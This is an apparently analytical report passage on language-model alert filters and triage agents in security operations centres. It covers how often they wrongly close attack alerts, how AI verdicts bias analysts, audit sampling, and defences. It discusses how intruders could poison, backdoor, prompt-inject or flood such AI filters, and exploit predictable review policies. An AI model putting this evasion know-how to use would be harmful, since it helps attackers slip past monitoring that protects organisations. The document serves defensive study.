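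Attacks are also far too common in the simulator. The worlds used to test the full pipeline had about 49 attacks a day, or one for every four employees. This inflates the share of correct alerts in the analysts' queue. Gemini 4 left them about 124 alerts a day, of which 5.8 were false. If the company had one detected attack a day, with the same number of alerts per attack and the same number of false positives, analysts would get about four correct alerts and six false ones. Frequent attacks might also help detection, because two attacks on the same identity can push its risk over a threshold that neither would reach alone.

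These weaknesses affect the exact percentages more than the comparison between designs, since every design was tested on the same attacks and logs. An experiment that did not use this simulator also supports the finding that triage models wrongly close many attack alerts.

### Similar failures on recorded attacks

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai and colleagues, October 2026) tested language-model agents on logs recorded during a four-day attack. Each agent started with a single alert and had to search the logs before dismissing or escalating it. The test contained 225 attack alerts and 1,022 benign ones. The paper tested five ways of organising the same model, GPT-4.1.

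All five methods dismissed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70.2 per cent. The simplest method, which allowed at most three searches and no review, did best. Asking the model to check its own conclusion made the results worse. One method of self-checking corrected 25 wrong decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong.

Many of the errors followed searches that found nothing. One method, in which each result guides the next search, dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one did. This is worrying for C2 because an agent investigating the laptop's beacon might search for earlier activity involving the server, which the intruder set up last week, and find none. The lack of history should make the server more suspicious, but an agent may treat it as a reason to close the alert.

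Tsegai and colleagues built a system called AIDA to correct these habits. One agent gathers evidence and reaches a verdict, and a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first one's reasoning. A third decides, and may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or if the search was thorough enough to justify closing the alert. AIDA dismissed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts, but it sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0 per cent for the other methods.

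These figures count alerts, so they are not directly comparable with Canale's counts of lost attacks. All 225 attack alerts came from one campaign, and even the worst method left about 67 of them open, so by his measure it would not have lost the attack. However, 220 of the alerts concerned two noisy kinds of web server scan. AIDA caught 217 of those but missed all three alerts about a third kind of scan, and one of two about an attempt to gain higher privileges. If each of these four steps counted as a separate attack, AIDA would have lost one of them despite its low error rate. Three alerts are too few to judge AIDA by, as the researchers point out, but a quiet C2 channel may produce no more than that.

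AIDA's F1 score also depends heavily on the model that runs it, ranging from 9.8 to 95.2 per cent across five openly available models. In a second recorded attack, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts because its search returned only the alert it had started with, and all three agents accepted that result as enough.

A SOC could reproduce part of AIDA's cautious behaviour with a rule that no alert may be closed when the model's searches found nothing. Across all the investigations by the five simpler methods, this rule would have kept open 211 attack alerts that the agents wrongly dismissed, along with 937 harmless ones that they correctly dismissed. That is between four and five harmless alerts for each attack alert saved, which is worthwhile if missing an attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. But 18 per cent of the alerts in this test concerned attacks, and a SOC with a lower share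 would have to keep open more harmless alerts for each attack alert saved.

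## Checking the alerts that the filter has closed

A closing policy keeps some alerts away from the model, but the model still closes many others. The SOC has to recheck closed alerts to find the model's mistakes. Analysts could do this, but a trial with professional analysts suggests that they miss far more attacks after seeing an AI label activity as harmless.

### How an AI's verdict affects analysts

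Antipov (2026) says that analysts missed three times as many attacks when an AI had told them "safe" as when they worked without advice. The Russian site SecurityLab published the article, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, in October.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) almost certainly describes the trial behind this claim. Microsoft asked 167 security analysts from outside the company to classify 25 emails each. Microsoft employees had reported the emails as suspicious, but most were harmless. A control group of 52 analysts worked without advice and received the emails in random order. Another 56 saw the verdict of Microsoft's AI agent and a short explanation, with the emails that the agent had classified as malicious first. The remaining 59 received the emails in the same order but did not know that an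 AI had sorted them.

The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono introduced errors by changing the verdict on ten malicious emails to "not malicious" and attaching to each an explanation that would suit a similar harmless email. Each analyst's queue contained one of these emails. Bono also told the advised group that about 95 per cent of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of their queues.

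In the control group, 17 per cent of analysts missed the attack, compared with 46 per cent in the group that saw the wrong verdict, which is 2.7 times the rate. Each analyst had only one such email, so these percentages correspond to about 9 of 52 analysts and 26 of 56. By a rough calculation, the true ratio could be anywhere between 1.4 and 5, so the effect is probably real, but "three times" is imprecise.

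The order of the emails may explain part of the difference. The advised analysts always saw the mislabelled email after the five that the agent had labelled malicious, while the control group could see it at any point. The group with the same order but no advice could have shown how much the order mattered, but Bono does not report how often that group missed the mislabelled emails.

Analysts in the control group also wrongly called 35 per cent of the harmless emails malicious, compared with 14 per cent in the advised group. The AI's verdict seems to have made analysts more likely to call any email harmless, rather than worse at telling harmless and malicious emails apart.

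Analysts who review emails that the agent calls harmless can catch attacks that it misses. Bono concludes that they should not spend time on these emails, because they will mostly agree with the agent anyway. That makes sense if the only aim is to use analysts' time efficiently, but more than half of the advised analysts still caught the attack that the agent had missed, and automatic closing would have missed it every time. If an agent wrongly called 20 malicious emails harmless, then on the trial's figures automatic closing would miss all 20, advised reviewers about nine, and reviewers without advice three or four.

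In the trial, Microsoft tested its own product on phishing emails. An alert about a beacon gives a reviewer less to read than an email does, so the miss rates could be quite different. Miss rates may soon matter for other alerts too, because Microsoft has extended the same agent to some identity and cloud alerts in a preview version, according to its *Security Alert Triage Agent*.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations who had used language models. They were becoming less worried about false positives and more worried about attacks that people would miss by relying too much on a model. They also repeatedly raised data poisoning and prompt injection, which were not on the interviewers' list of risks. In a survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the training organisation SANS, 63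 per cent reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats (Help Net Security, *The best defense against AI attacks*, 2026).

### What a reviewer should see

A reviewer should judge an alert before seeing the model's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about language models that check software for flaws, summarises the research on people and notes that asking them to decide first reduces over-reliance. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a SOC cannot assume that results from other fields will carry over.

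To hide the filter's verdict from reviewers, the SOC should mix the sampled alerts into the ordinary queue without marking them. If the audit has its own queue, reviewers know that the filter closed every alert in it, even without a label. The SOC can also add alerts from known attacks to measure how many the reviewers miss.

Showing reviewers the filter's verdict after they have decided can still do harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they revised their estimate towards the AI's and crossed a threshold of 25 per cent. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases, but replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38. Experts under time pressure did not abandon correct answers more often, but the resulting errors were larger.

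A SOC can avoid this problem by recording the reviewer's judgement before they see the model's explanation. If the reviewer first calls a closed alert malicious, the SOC should reopen it and keep it open until a second analyst has examined it, even if the reviewer changes their mind after reading the explanation. Recording the reviewer's final judgement as well shows how often reviewers switch to the model's verdict. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used the same sequence in an experiment where participants classified each aircraft, saw a recommendation and then confirmed or changed their answer.

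Reviewers can still use AI to collect evidence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an assistant in a working SOC that gathers evidence from several systems and drafts a report, while the analyst makes the final decision. For an audit, the SOC could show the reviewer the evidence without the draft. The reviewer would still need access to the original logs, because evidence that leaves out the laptop's infected attachment could mislead the reviewer as much as a wrong verdict.

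A confidence score is not a safe substitute for a verdict. In a simulation by Chowdhury and Tanvir, poorly calibrated confidence scores increased the number of missed attacks. The simulation assumed that analysts would escalate an alert only if its score was at least 0.7, so it shows how damaging that behaviour would be, but not whether real analysts behave that way. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed a study with people to find out.

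### What a random audit can find

An audit sample is a random selection of closed alerts that analysts examine anyway. Suppose analysts review a share *q* of all closures, and an intrusion produces *k* closed alerts. Each alert escapes review with probability 1 − *q*, so all of them escape with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*. The chance that analysts review at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

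Reviewing an alert is not the same as recognising the attack. If a reviewer recognises it with probability *r*, the chance of catching the intrusion is 1 − (1 − *qr*)^*k*, as long as the reviewers' errors are independent. The table uses the two miss rates from Bono's trial as examples, with 1 per cent of closures reviewed:

| Closed alerts about the intrusion | At least one reviewed | Attack recognised if reviewers miss 17% | Attack recognised if reviewers miss 46% |
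|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 26% | 22% | 15% |
| 100 | 63% | 57% | 42% |
| 300 | 95% | 92% | 80% |

An audit therefore works well against a noisy intruder but badly against a quiet one. The last two columns are also optimistic for beacons, because reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent. The laptop's alerts all look alike, so a reviewer who mistakes one for the updater's will probably do the same with the next. If there is a 46 per cent chance that reviewers will misjudge every alert in the same way, 300 alerts give a 51 per cent chance of recognising the attack instead of 80 per cent, and no number of alerts could raise it above 54 per cent. Rotating reviewers and varying the evidence they see might help.

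The 17 per cent figure is probably about right for experienced analysts. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security incidents, reports that tier 2 analysts typically recognise 85 to 90 per cent of real attacks under time pressure, but it cites only unspecified SOC data for this.

Reviewer error does less damage in an audit of closed alerts than in ordinary triage. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates that, with analysts who are right 90 per cent of the time, detection falls from 97.1 per cent under minimal review to 88.5 per cent under full review, because the analysts wrongly dismiss some of the attacks that the system found. False alarms also fall, from 12.6 to 0.7 per cent. In an audit, reviewers can reopen alerts but cannot close any that the filter left open, so their mistakes reduce the benefit of the audit without adding missed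 attacks, unless the SOC also uses their verdicts as training labels.

### How merging alerts changes the odds

SOCs often merge repeated alerts so that analysts do not have to read the same alert hundreds of times. Merging lowers *k*. If each of the laptop's 288 daily connections produced a closed alert, a 1 per cent audit would have a 94 per cent chance of including at least one of them on the first day. If the SOC merged the alerts into one case a day, a month of beaconing would produce 30 cases, and the chance would be 26 per cent over the whole month. If it merged the whole month into a single case, the chance would be 1 per cent.

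Merging also leaves fewer cases to review, so the SOC can review a larger share of them. If 10,000 closed alerts a day became 1,000 cases and analysts still reviewed 100 items a day, *q* would rise to 10 per cent. If command-and-control traffic then produced one case a day for a month, analysts would have a 96 per cent chance of reviewing at least one of them. The SOC would lose this benefit if it merged the alerts but still reviewed only 1 per cent.

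Another solution is to sample individual alerts and review the whole case that each belongs to. A case with 288 alerts is then far more likely to be picked than a case with one. The updater's cases would also be picked repeatedly, but reviewers could skip a case they had recently examined if nothing about it had changed.

Analysts have little time to audit closed alerts. In a Vectra AI survey that Antipov cites, 1,450 security professionals said that 63 per cent of their organisations' alerts went unaddressed. Antipov notes that the company sells detection products and that the figure comes from people's answers rather than logs. Even so, an audit has to compete for time with alerts that nobody has read.

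An audit is also slower than reviewing alerts as they arrive. In a simulation from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, analysts who reviewed every alert contained 32 of 73 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. When a language model could close alerts and isolate machines automatically, the SOC contained only 17, though in a median of 8.9 minutes, and analysts had six reviews a day instead of 76. An audit could find some of the attacks whose alerts the model closed, but perhaps not until the next day.

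### What a clean audit proves

Suppose analysts review 3,000 closed alerts and find no attacks. If the true share of attacks among closures is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000. It falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent, so the SOC can be 95 per cent confident that the share is lower than that. (For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of alerts gives nearly the same answer.)

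Even if at most 0.1 per cent of closed alerts are attacks, a filter that closes 10,000 alerts a day could dismiss up to ten attack alerts daily. This limit holds only if reviewers recognise every attack. If they miss 46 per cent, it rises to about 18 a day.

At 100 reviews a day, the SOC would need a month to collect this sample. If each review took ten minutes, the work would take nearly 17 hours of analyst time a day. To lower the limit to one attack alert a day, analysts would have to review 30,000 closures, which would take 300 days at the same pace. The intruder on the laptop might produce only one alert a day and could be gone before the audit ended.

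A clean audit is therefore good evidence that the filter is not closing attack alerts on a large scale, but very weak evidence that it is not hiding one particular intruder. The SOC can improve its chances of finding an intruder by sampling more heavily where one would probably be. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 closures concern servers that no machine in the organisation had contacted before last week. If analysts use half of their 100 reviews on these and the rest on a random sample of the other closures, an alert about a new server has a 50 per cent chance of review. With one alert a day, analysts would almost certainly examine the laptop's beacon within the first week.

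An intruder who expects reviewers to favor alerts about new servers can use an older one, so half of the reviews should stay random. Analysts also need to account for the uneven sampling when they estimate what share of all closed alerts are attacks. Otherwise, their estimate will be too high if attacks are more common among new servers.

### Checks that do not depend on the sample

Several other checks can find wrongly closed alerts, and each works best against different kinds of manipulation:

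| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated C2 | A filter or shared baseline that has learned to accept ordinary beacons | A backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test; an unfamiliar disguise |
| Rescoring after new threat intelligence | Any manipulation, once somebody has identified the server or malware | Servers and malware that nobody has reported |
| Expiry dates on exceptions | Exceptions that an intruder provoked or exploits | Attacks that finish before the expiry date; habits learned by the model |
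| A second model with different inputs | Evasion or prompt injection that affects only one model's inputs; a backdoor in one model | Poisoned labels that both models learned from |
| Alarms on closure rates | Flooding; sudden changes after a model update | Slow poisoning; a quiet beacon |

In a simulated C2 test, a harmless program on a company machine contacts a server that the SOC controls, in a beacon-like pattern. Staff trace the activity through every stage, from the sensor's log to the analysts' queue. Unlike replaying recorded attacks against a retrained model, which tests only the model, this test also finds a sensor that has stopped sending data or a rule that suppresses the alert before it reaches the filter. SecurityBrief US reports similar advice to combine reviews of automatically closed alerts with red-team exercises, in which staff imitate attackers.

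The SOC should run the test on machines in several departments and repeat it fairly often. If the alerts from 20 independent tests all reach an analyst, the filter could still be closing up to 14 per cent of such beacons, at the same 95 per cent confidence.

This test could make the filter worse. An analyst who recognises the simulated beacon may correctly close the alert as harmless, and the filter may then learn from that label that beacons are harmless. The SOC should remove test alerts from the training data or label them malicious.

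Suppose a security company identifies the laptop's server as malicious three weeks after the first alert. If the SOC has kept its closed alerts, it can search them for that server and reopen the laptop's alerts. This works whether the intruder used poisoning, evasion or a cover story, because the search does not depend on the filter's output. Rerunning the filter would be less reliable, because a poisoned model might close the alerts again despite the new information.

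The SOC has to keep the original destinations and file identifiers long enough to search them after an attack is discovered. SolarWinds' infected updates carried valid signatures from March 2020, but FireEye did not publish its account until December. A SOC that deleted closed alerts after 90 days could not have searched for the earliest connections. Searches should also take dates into account, since an address that is malicious now may have belonged to somebody else at the time of the connection.

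This check works only after somebody has discovered the server. If an intruder uses a new server for each victim, those servers may never appear in threat intelligence.

Most exceptions in the public SigmaHQ rules were still in force after three years. An expiry date limits how long an intruder can exploit an exception that nobody needs, but only if staff justify each exception again instead of renewing it automatically. A SOC with 1,300 exceptions that each last a year would have to review about five every working day.

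A learned filter has no list of exceptions that can be set to expire. The nearest equivalent is to suspend automatic closing for a category of alert every few months and send analysts a fixed number of those alerts. Analysts should judge them without seeing the category's past closure rate, because it would also tell them the expected answer.

A second model is more useful if it examines different evidence from the first. For example, the first could judge the timing and destination of connections while the second reads host logs about the program that opened them. Disguised traffic would then affect only the first model. If the second model reads no free text, it would also not be vulnerable to prompt injection.

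*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* shows that changing how a language model investigates can matter more than running it several times. Five methods using the same model all missed the same 26 of 225 attack alerts. AIDA, the system in which one agent challenges another's verdict, escalated 23 of those 26. It also found more evidence, and only ten of its investigations into attack alerts included a search that returned nothing, compared with 97 to 208 for each of the other methods.

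The second model leaves more harmless alerts open if both models have to agree before an alert closes. Suppose each model would close 80 per cent of 10,000 harmless alerts. If their decisions were independent, they would agree to close only 6,400, leaving 3,600 open instead of the 2,000 that one model would leave. Using disagreements only to choose which closed alerts to audit would create less work.

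**Alarms on closure rates.** A sudden rise in closures may mean that an intruder is flooding the SOC with alerts, that a new model is too lenient or that a detector has broken. The SOC should monitor each category and machine separately, because ten extra closed alerts about a beacon stand out more clearly in a category that normally has 20 closures a day than in the overall total. However, separate monitoring can itself cause false alarms. If the SOC monitors 1,000 machines and each has a 1 per cent chance of crossing the limit on an ordinary day, staff will receive about ten false alarms a day.

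As with retraining, the SOC should also compare closure rates with a fixed earlier period, so that it notices a gradual rise.

### The Cyber AI Profile

In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The first two areas apply to an alert filter, because it is an AI system used for defence and must itself be secured. The profile is voluntary and organised around outcomes, so a SOC still has to choose an audit rate and decide who may reopen an alert.

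### Hiding an attack among false alarms

An intruder can also overwhelm the analysts who do the checking with too many alerts. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, call this an informational denial-of-service attack. The intruder launches many feints, which are low-effort attacks meant to raise alerts, so that analysts have no attention left for the real attack. In the paper's example, an attacker repeatedly tries wrong passwords on a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor.

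Their proposed defence, RADAMS, makes some alerts less noticeable so that an operator can finish examining others without interruption. It selects which alerts to play down by their category labels, such as the affected system or the severity. The researchers model how stress affects an operator's work. RADAMS uses reinforcement learning to adjust its selection based on the results of the operator's inspections. In simulations, it reduced the risk from flooding by up to 20 per cent.

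In their simulations, Huang and Zhu also found that the most destructive floods take more effort than they are worth to the attacker. When feints take a lot of effort, the attacker's best strategy is to mix them with real attacks. But a failed login takes an intruder almost no effort, so the effort required may do little to protect an ordinary SOC from flooding.

As with false-positive filters, an intruder who learns which categories RADAMS plays down can hide the real attack in one of them. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem two years earlier. If analysts always examine alerts in the same order, an attacker can choose attacks whose alerts they rarely reach, so the paper proposes choosing partly at random which alerts to examine.

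Choosing at random which alerts to examine can reduce the loss an attacker can expect to cause. Suppose analysts have time each day to examine either beacon alerts or login alerts. A missed beacon attack causes a loss of 3 units, and a missed login attack causes a loss of 1. If analysts always examine beacon alerts, the attacker uses logins and causes a loss of 1 every time. If analysts examine beacon alerts on a random 75 per cent of days and login alerts on the rest, a beacon attack has an expected loss of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and a login attack has an expected loss of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The expected loss is then at most 0.75, even if the attacker knows the policy.

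Real SOCs have many more types of alert, and the best choice also depends on which alerts analysts have not yet examined. Tong and colleagues therefore compute the policy in stages. They begin with a few strategies for each side and solve that small game. They then use neural networks to search for a better strategy for each side against the other's current mixture, add these strategies to the game, and solve it again. In experiments on network intrusion and fraud data, the resulting policy was more effective than the alternatives in nearly all cases, including when some assumptions about the attacker were wrong.

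The method assumes that an attack fails if analysts examine its alerts in time. Bono's trial suggests this assumption is optimistic, especially if analysts have already seen a reassuring verdict. Neither proposal was tested on working analysts during a flood of alerts.

Flooding can also weaken an audit. If analysts review a fixed 100 closures a day, and an intruder raises the number of closures from 10,000 to 50,000, the audit rate drops from 1 to 0.2 per cent. If 100 of the closed alerts are about the real intrusion, the chance of reviewing at least one of them falls from 63 to 18 per cent. The SOC can prevent this by reserving some reviews for each category of alert, so that a flood of failed logins does not use up the reviews meant for beacons.

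A flood of alerts may also tempt the SOC to let the filter close more of them until the queue is manageable again. The intruder would then benefit even after the flood ended, particularly if the filter learned from the extra closures. It is safer to leave the excess alerts open and unread, group them by source, and keep them out of the training data until somebody knows what caused the flood.
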